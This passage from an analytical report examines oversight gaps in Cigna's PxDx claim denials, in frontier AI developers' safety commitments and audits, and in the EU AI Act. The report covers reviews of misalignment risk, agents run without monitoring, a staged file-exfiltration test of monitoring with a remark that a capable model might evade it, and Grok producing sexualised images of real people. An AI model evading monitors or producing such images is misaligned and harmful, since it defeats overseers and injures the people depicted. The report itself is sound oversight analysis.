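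Cigna has also defended the doctors' work in court. In its part of the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it states that directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal, and that the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate. Cigna says directors could be quick because the coverage policies already contained the medical evidence.

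Some of this is disputed. ProPublica reported that Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds. PxDx also did more than speed up payments. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. It added the test to the PxDx list after its officials estimated that doing so would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million.

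If Cigna is right that a mismatch of codes is nearly always a good reason to refuse a claim, a second or two might be enough to confirm the mismatch. This would defend the software, but it would leave the doctor with almost nothing to do. The 94% figure doesn't show whether the doctors' review matters either, because it describes claims that no doctor looks at. To judge the oversight, one would need to know what happened to the other 6%, especially how often a director decided that Cigna should pay after all, but Cigna's statement doesn't give that number.

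### The lawsuit

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and the case is still far from a verdict. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California decided which claims could continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order does not establish how Cigna's doctors behaved.

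The patients' plans stated that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the software and signed the results. The judge rejected that reading because it would let software decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", which contradicted the plain language of the plans. The claim that Cigna had breached its duty to the patients could therefore go ahead, as could a claim under California's unfair competition law.

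Three of the six plaintiffs lost these claims because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that their refusals had never gone through PxDx. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the benefits themselves, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, so a trial could establish what the doctors did without determining how many refusals were wrong.

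A third plaintiff whose claims had survived left the case in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), leaving two. Later that month the parties asked the court for more time. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) would give the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask to represent everyone in the same position, with arguments on that question running until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 2027. By August Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut.

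In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The label matters because some new laws apply only to particular kinds of technology.

### What state laws now require

State legislatures have responded mainly by requiring a person to take part in the decision. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Three of these laws are in force, and the last takes effect in January 2028. Including states with earlier laws, such as California, Texas and Arizona, more than a dozen now have rules. The new laws share the principle that an algorithm may not make the final decision to deny coverage.

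Cigna could say that PxDx never made the final decision, since a doctor signed every refusal. Whether a law would stop batch signing therefore depends on how it describes the doctor's task. Arizona's law, as Fox News reported, requires a licensed physician to conduct an "individual review" and use "independent medical judgment", and signing 50 claims in ten seconds would be hard to reconcile with either requirement. Alabama's law calls for decisions to reflect the patient's own clinical circumstances, according to Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). By contrast, batch signing might well satisfy a bill advanced by Oklahoma lawmakers, which would require human review but not necessarily independent judgment, as described in PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

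A law that covers only "artificial intelligence" may miss a matching system like PxDx. Maryland avoids this problem by requiring quarterly reports to its insurance commissioner on whether "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" played a part in denials, according to the American Medical Association.

Even a well-drafted state law may not reach many patients. Monahan points out that ERISA, the federal law governing employer-sponsored health plans, overrides much of state law and gives patients few remedies. A December 2025 presidential order is also meant to override most state AI laws, though Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had still not published its evaluation of those laws, which was due in March.

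### Why a signature is weak evidence

Like the bank's reviewers, Cigna's directors needed time, information and authority for their signatures to provide meaningful oversight, and they appear to have lacked at least the time and information.

No doctor can consider 121,000 medical claims in two months, but more time alone would not have helped much, because the directors also lacked information. Former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent to them for refusal did not include even basic facts such as the patient's race and gender. A director who saw two codes that didn't match could not know that a patient like van Terheyden had bone pain, or that his doctor had a good hunch. A reviewer who has only the data the software used can catch a software malfunction but not a case that the rule handles badly.

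It is less clear how much authority Cigna's medical directors had in practice. They were formally free to approve a claim, and Cigna says they could and did overturn refusals on appeal. But formal authority can have little effect if reviewers are reluctant to use it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, notes that operators may hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. They may also feel unqualified to challenge it.

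Disagreeing with PxDx also took more work than agreeing. A director could refuse 50 claims with a click, but would presumably have had to open the file to approve one on medical grounds. Former executives told ProPublica that the ordinary process for refusing a claim, which involved a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves. PxDx saved money because doctors skipped this work. Each month Cigna sent its directors a scorecard of how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases. A director who stopped to read files would have looked slow, even if Cigna never rewarded anyone for refusing a claim.

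Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would make the decision, so if the plaintiffs' account is correct, signing denials in batches was a policy-practice gap. If the plans had promised only a signature, it would have been a means-ends gap.

### Experiments on human reviewers

Cigna's working conditions do not seem to be the only problem. Researchers have tested reviewers who have more time and can see the case for themselves, and the results are still not very encouraging. The usual explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it.

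Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Megalokonomou, Goulas and Sotirakopoulos with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. All of them saw the same student work with a deliberately wrong grade, which was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told one group that a fellow teacher had given the grade and the other group that an AI system had. Teachers corrected lenient grades at similar rates in both groups, but they were significantly less likely to correct a harsh grade if they believed it came from an AI. The AI label widened what the researchers call the grading fairness gap by 22%. (This is a relative change in a gap, so it doesn't mean that teachers missed 22% more of the harsh errors.)

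The harsh grades are the closest parallel to insurance, where the software sends doctors only refusals. Megalokonomou suggests that people take an AI's strictness as a sign of competence. The teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology, so choosing better-qualified reviewers may not solve the problem. But grading one piece of work in a study differs from reviewing claims all day for an employer, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be among insurance doctors.

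In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They could see the applicants' details, but they were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to overrule the system.

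Reviewers can also make a tool's output worse. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova summarise a 2021 experiment in which 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, read short profiles of people who had taken a maths test and predicted how well they had done. The students could take advice from a statistical model or other people. The researchers chose the advice so that both sources gave almost identical estimates, and told the students that both were equally accurate.

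When the students had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose to delegate to the model 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average. They were also less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and tended to change it by less when they did.

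An emergency brake should do the opposite, but the result is perhaps not so surprising, because the students had no special expertise and probably couldn't tell which estimates were badly wrong. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about doctors with full medical records, but it is quite relevant to doctors who see only two codes. It also suggests that letting people intervene can make them more willing to use a tool without improving the results.

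Experience does not seem to remove the bias either. The EDPS paper cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate.

### Do oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued, drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He thought the policies also did harm by legitimising flawed tools. An agency can adopt a controversial algorithm on the assurance that a person will check it, and when the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can point to that person. Green proposed that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show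 evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit the justification for public review and approval.

The EDPS accepts much of the diagnosis. In its paper, it warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability. But it treats oversight as something organisations can design well or badly. To be *meaningful*, a person's involvement must improve the quality of decisions rather than be a formality, and to be *effective* it must actually improve outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The EDPS applies these standards to rule-based systems as well as AI, so they would cover PxDx.

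It also describes conditions that make such oversight more likely. Operators need enough time to react, an interface that helps them intervene, training, and real authority to depart from the recommendation. The system should show the confidence level of its output and how it reached that output, and it should pass unusual cases to a person. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises the deployer to treat the system as if it made the decisions on its own.

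Both positions reject the assumption that a person in the loop is a safeguard, and they differ mainly on who should have to prove what, and when. Green's worry about legitimacy seems right for PxDx, where a doctor's signature turned the output of a matching table into a medical decision. But review can still be useful. The outside doctor who read van Terheyden's record saw that the test was justified without needing any special method. That reviewer had the file, a single case to decide and no employer with a stake in the answer.

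The weakness of the EDPS approach is that its conditions can become indicators themselves. An organisation can file a training certificate, display a confidence score and include the power to overrule in the job description, and its reviewers may still approve everything. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Schwemer and Koivisto make a related criticism of EU law, including the AI Act's oversight requirement. They argue that researchers should test the quality, timing and expertise of human input instead of assuming that it works, but a suitable test is difficult to find.

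### Agreement rates and planted errors

The easiest number to get is the *agreement rate*, the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers accept. As with the bank's log, a high rate could mean that the tool is good, as Cigna might argue, or that reviewers are not checking its recommendations.

The agreement rate cannot settle this, because it depends on the tool and the reviewers together. Let *e* be the share of the tool's refusals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong refusals that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct refusals that they overrule by mistake. Then:

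agreement rate = 1 − [*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*]

Many combinations give the same result. In these invented examples, reviewers consider 1,000 refusals and never overrule a correct one:

| | Wrong refusals | Caught by reviewers | Agreement rate | Wrong refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful reviewers | 10 | 10 | 99% | 0 |
| Poor tool, careless reviewers | 200 | 10 | 99% | 190 |
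| Perfect tool, reviewers who read nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Poor tool, reviewers who read nothing | 200 | 0 | 100% | 200 |

Successful appeals don't resolve the question either, because most patients never appeal. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

A better measure is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The organisation selects cases in which independent experts, having seen the full file, agreed that a refusal would be wrong. It mixes these into the reviewers' normal work as recommended refusals and counts how many of the recommendations they reject. Staff remove the planted cases before any letter goes out. Because every planted refusal is wrong, the share that reviewers reject directly estimates *c*, however accurate the tool is. The experiment with Greek teachers worked in much the same way, using wrong grades instead of wrong refusals.

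Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 100 planted errors. Their catch rate is 12%, or between about 7% and 20% allowing for chance. Suppose they also agree with 99% of ordinary refusals and are right whenever they overrule one. The agreement rate proves nothing alone, but combined with the catch rate it gives an estimate of the tool's error rate, roughly 0.01/0.12, or 8%. About 83 of every 1,000 refusals are then wrong, and about 73 of those stand.

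The catch rate for planted errors has limits as a measure. A reviewer who overruled everything would catch every planted error, so the organisation must also count how often reviewers reject correct refusals. If the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, the catch rate will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. Reviewers who know about the tests may become more careful, which is welcome but may last only while the tests continue. The experts also need to judge what the patient was entitled to, because if they merely apply the insurer's coverage policy, the test cannot detect a bad policy.

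At Cigna, a suitable planted error would have been a claim whose codes did not match but whose medical file showed that the test was necessary. Directors who saw only the codes would have missed almost all such errors, however careful they were. Replacing the directors or giving them an extra minute per claim would have changed little unless they could also see the file.

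## Safety and transparency as published documents: the commitments of frontier AI developers

ProPublica needed internal documents and former employees to find out how Cigna's doctors worked. Outsiders know even less about what happens inside frontier AI companies, so they judge whether a developer meets its principles of safety and transparency mainly from documents the developer itself writes and publishes. These are usually a framework for managing severe risks, a report released with each new model, and a summary of the training data.

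### What the developers promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) divides the commitments into three groups. On product safety, companies would test models for dangerous abilities, with outside help, and share what they learned about risks. On security, they would reward people who report flaws and protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. On public trust, they would help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

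The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. The July version applied only to models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time, so on a strict reading it might not have covered a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Elon Musk's xAI, made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, defining the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. Unlike the 2023 commitments, this gives outsiders a condition under which a company has to stop, although each company sets its own level.

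### What the law requires them to publish

California has since made some of this compulsory for the largest developers through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with the most computing power must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework.

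SB 53 therefore makes one kind of policy-practice gap illegal. It does much less about means-ends gaps, because the developer decides what the framework says. A company that skips an outside test breaks the law if it promised outside testing of every model, but probably not if it promised only to "consider" outside testing, so its lawyers have reason to advise promising less.

Another Californian law, AB 2013, took effect at the same time and requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued to block the law shortly before it took effect, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. But the required summary can be quite general. If a developer wrote that it used public web pages, licensed material and user data,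 a novelist would still not know whether her books were included.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet binding duties in the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Much of the documentation goes to the European Commission's AI Office rather than the public. This is less transparent, but it may be a better check, because a regulator can ask follow-up questions and, since August 2026, impose fines.

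### Scores for the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues tried to find out whether the 16 companies that made commitments to the White House had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, using the commitments' own words, and looked for public evidence from each company on each indicator up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point if it had published enough to show that it satisfied the indicator.

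The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The next company, IBM, scored 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

The scores varied even more by commitment, and some are easy to misread:

| Commitment or indicator | Result | Reason for caution |
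|---|---|---|
| Helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images | Average of 92% | Some companies earned full marks because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did averaged 84%. |
| Taking part in a forum for sharing information | All 16 companies | Membership of one government consortium was enough. |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 of 16 companies | Some companies may share information without being free to disclose it. |
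| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34% | Publicity helps such schemes work, so a zero is more telling here than elsewhere. |
| Protecting model weights | Average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero | Publishing too much about security can weaken it. |

The study's main limit, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that it scores disclosure rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could keep the other seven without disclosing anything about them. As with null compliance, a zero for protecting model weights might mean that anyone in the office can copy them, or that the company has excellent security and doesn't discuss it.

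A point is not strong evidence of good conduct either. The researchers gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although they noted that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They consistently credited a helpful step even where the company also did something that worked against it. This is perhaps the only workable rule for a commitment as vague as "protecting children", but it lets a company earn the point while children on its platforms are no safer.

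Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 76% of them before discussing the rest. Companies earned about half of all the points, so random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. The initial agreement was therefore roughly midway between chance and full agreement. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to the wording of the commitments. A company can easily argue that it has kept a promise if two careful readers of the same documents often can't agree on whether it has.

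### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators that range from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models after release. The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024, and fell to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, each scored 14.

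Part of the fall comes from changes in the survey. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But scores also fell sharply for several companies that were in both editions, by 37 points for Mistral, 29 for Meta and 14 for OpenAI. Anthropic, Google and Amazon lost between 2 and 6 points each, which the new indicators could easily explain. The clearest evidence of a real decline is information that a company used to publish and no longer does. AI21 Labs was among the top three companies in 2025, but it no longer disclosed the computation and energy it used for training, as it had in 2024.

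The index and the White House study rank companies differently. IBM was well behind OpenAI on the White House commitments but far ahead of it on the index. The studies cover different dates and measure different things. OpenAI had published a lot about testing for dangerous abilities, which counted for more in the White House study, while the index gives a lot of weight to training data and computing power, which most companies are secretive about. The same company can therefore look transparent or secretive depending on which indicators a study uses.

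Companies tend to publish results from safety tests, but Wan and colleagues found that outsiders often cannot reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability or caution the test is meant to measure. A company can therefore satisfy a transparency requirement by publishing many results, yet leave readers unable to judge what they mean.

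The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. If so, they would do just enough on the indicators people can see.

### xAI's framework and Grok's images

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It took six. The August version dealt mainly with malicious use, especially help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and with the loss of human control over AI. It was unusually specific in some places. xAI's model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in its tests, for example, and its rate of dishonesty on a test called MASK should be below one half. A number like this is easy to verify, but a model that lied in 49%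 of the test cases would pass.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, so that they appeared in bikinis or partly undressed. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Elon Musk, xAI's founder, said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. His statement is compatible with the estimate, because a sexualised image need not show nudity.

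xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January the company said it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for all users. Reuters journalists who tested Grok after the announcement found that it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they said that the person had not consented. The British regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission all opened investigations that month. An investigation is not a finding that the company broke the law, but xAI's own changes suggest it accepted that Grok had been doing something it should not.

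None of this required xAI to breach the main tests in its framework. Grok could refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, satisfy the numerical limits and still produce images of a stranger undressed on request. SB 53 has a similar gap. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a framework that never mentions sexual images could comply with the law. This is partial compliance, because the framework addresses some of the purposes of safety but leaves out privacy and harms to individuals.

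xAI also failed in a simpler way. Its acceptable use policy already banned much of what happened, including the sexualisation of children and pornographic depictions of real people, but the company let its own product violate the policy. A broader framework would have filled the gap on paper, but someone also had to test the image editor with the requests that users were likely to make. This wouldn't have needed advanced safety research, since the requests were obvious and users made them in public.

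### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes more about its risks than most developers, so it is a better test of how much an outside reader can verify. The company argues in its Risk Reports that catastrophic harm from its models is unlikely. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these arguments. It has had access to material that ordinary readers don't get, so its reviews give some idea of what they miss.

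METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim, in its February 2026 Risk Report, that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic based the claim partly on a survey about use of the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the Risk Report alone.

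The next Risk Report, from August, claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* was low as of July 2026. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that a higher risk would have come to light.

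Anthropic and METR reached the same conclusion but disagreed about how much the safeguards were contributing, which a reader who looked only at the conclusion would miss. The reason for the verdict matters more here than the verdict itself, because it affects how to assess the next model. If a model is safe because it is weak, the argument for its safety gets worse with every improvement, even if the company follows the same procedures and publishes a report of the same length.

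The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published report would therefore have come away with too favourable a view and had no way to notice.

METR's view was also limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

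In October METR got much deeper access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it also used this access to review the August report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was low, but adds that the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic did use its right to redact the main study. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

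So METR learned more from the deeper access, but the public could check less of its reasoning. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. This is a useful protection because readers at least know that something is missing. Readers of the Risk Report's public version could not have confidently worked out the same about the monitoring examples.

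Five days before the misalignment review appeared, Anthropic explained its general approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Its solution is to give evaluators access similar to an employee's and let them publish their conclusions with supporting evidence. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

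Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

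The complaint about social ties seems weaker because METR later called its host's report "far from adequate", which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic chose to give METR access and could presumably withdraw it. METR's work is therefore not an independent audit in the strict sense, however independent-minded the people doing it are.

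### The case for publishing anyway

Developers who publish frameworks and risk reports argue, with good reason, that doing so creates commitments that outsiders can hold them to. Because xAI had promised a date for its framework, people noticed when it was late. METR could find the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had written down its argument and shown the evidence. When the Transparency Index began asking companies for reports in 2024, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators.

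Publication can also expose a company's own mistakes. Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses several lapses disclosed in the August report. In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. In another, a production training run directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. A company interested only in appearances would have had good reason to omit these. With SB 53 in force, a published framework also has some legal weight in California, which the 2023 commitments never had.

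Companies can change the commitments they have published. Time magazine reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped from its framework a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify a material change like this, but does not prevent the change. Outsiders could see that the pledge was gone and criticise Anthropic, but they couldn't hold the company to it.

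Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. They propose that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did for each part of it and, in particular, what they would not have done otherwise. Such a report would be hard to fill with existing activities. Unfortunately, none of the later agreements seems to have been built around one.

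Developers also have an incentive to keep their promises vague, because detailed ones give critics, and now prosecutors, more to use against them. If the penalty for breaking a promise grows and the penalty for vagueness does not, promises will probably become vaguer.

### Auditors by the end of the year

The newest set of promises adds outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord has four layers:

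1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

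In early December the companies agreed to a set of deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor, and the companies will announce a plan for the controls. Each will have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

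A company could meet every one of these deadlines without anyone learning whether its models are safe. It can sign a contract with an auditor, appoint a team, approve a standard and hold a meeting, all as easy to record as a reviewer's signature. An audit has to begin with steps like these, and it would be unreasonable to expect findings by New Year. But whether the audits become more than a formality depends on details that these milestones don't settle.

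The auditors will need standards to audit against, but they are due a month before the minimum standards, which are internal. If each company writes its own, an auditor may confirm only that the company fully complies with a weak standard, much as New York's auditors can certify a tool with an impact ratio of 0.3. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could help if they are willing to adopt one that some of them currently fail.

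In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doubts that anyone is ready to write such standards. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for an auditor to verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can, so that other scientists don't have to trust the investigators' judgement. This would also make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly evaluator, since a verdict with little evidence behind it would be less convincing than one with a lot.

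A search for evidence would probably be more informative than a checklist at this stage, but an assessment can use both. Some parts of the accord are concrete enough to test now. For instance, a company might say that its monitoring detects models that try to reach systems they should not. An auditor could test this by planting errors, the method suggested for insurance doctors. The auditor would stage, say, 100 attempts by an AI agent to copy files to an outside server, without telling the monitoring staff, and count how many they flag within an hour. If they flag 40, the test has exposed a problem that no framework would have revealed, and the company can be asked to improve that number by a certain date.

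This test would work only if the company could not choose the attempts, stop the test halfway or suppress the result. The auditor's contract should include these terms, though a company that wanted only the formality would have good reason to leave them out. Even with them, the test would measure only the monitoring, not how often a real model makes such attempts, and a capable model might make them in ways the auditor did not think to stage.

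## Many requirements, mostly self-assessed: the EU AI Act's conformity assessment

Frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, so a company can choose an easier standard. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives companies less freedom because it sets requirements for every "high-risk" AI system. These requirements cover most of the usual principles, which should make it harder to satisfy some and neglect the rest. But for many of these systems, the provider itself decides whether its system meets them.

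A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside approval, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III includes recruitment, credit scoring, decisions about welfare benefits and the sorting of emergency calls. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). A mark-up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the current text.

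### Seven requirements that apply together

A high-risk system must meet all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, so a provider cannot offset a failure on one with a good result on another. Most of these requirements leave an important decision to the provider.

| Requirement | What the provider must do | What it largely decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify, reduce and test for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
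| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data and examine it for bias | Which biases to look for |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Show how the system meets the requirements | How to demonstrate this |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Build in automatic logs | Which events are relevant |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Write instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits | When to give figures for particular groups |
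| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Which measures to build in and which to leave to the deployer |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reach an "appropriate" level and declare the accuracy | What level is appropriate |

Article 9 also requires providers to consider how the requirements affect one another and to find an appropriate balance. Providers must record any trade-offs in the technical documentation. The Act therefore makes them cover several principles and give at least some attention to how these interact. It also eases the invented bank's conflict between privacy and fairness, because it allows providers, under strict conditions, to process data on ethnic origin to detect and correct bias.

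Words like "appropriate" and "acceptable" weaken the requirements. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it. In practice, the provider does. Article 15 requires the provider to declare an accuracy level but sets no minimum. A single minimum could hardly suit every kind of system, but without one, two providers can hold themselves to very different standards.

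Article 17 also requires providers to have a *quality management system*, a set of written policies, procedures and instructions. It has 13 parts, including testing, data handling, incident reporting and who is responsible for what. The requirement applies to the company rather than any one product.

### Two routes to conformity

*Conformity assessment* is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the seven requirements. The Act has two procedures of its own for this.

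Under *internal control*, set out in Annex VI, the provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the technical documentation shows that the system is compliant, and that the design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. The provider must have tested the system earlier, but Annex VI does not require anyone to repeat a test.

The other procedure, in Annex VII, involves a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. It examines the provider's quality system and documentation, and can see the training and testing data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can get access to the trained model.

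Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems for nearly every use in Annex III. The exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where the provider needs a notified body unless it has fully applied official standards or specifications. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the existing law for that product, which often involves a notified body.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

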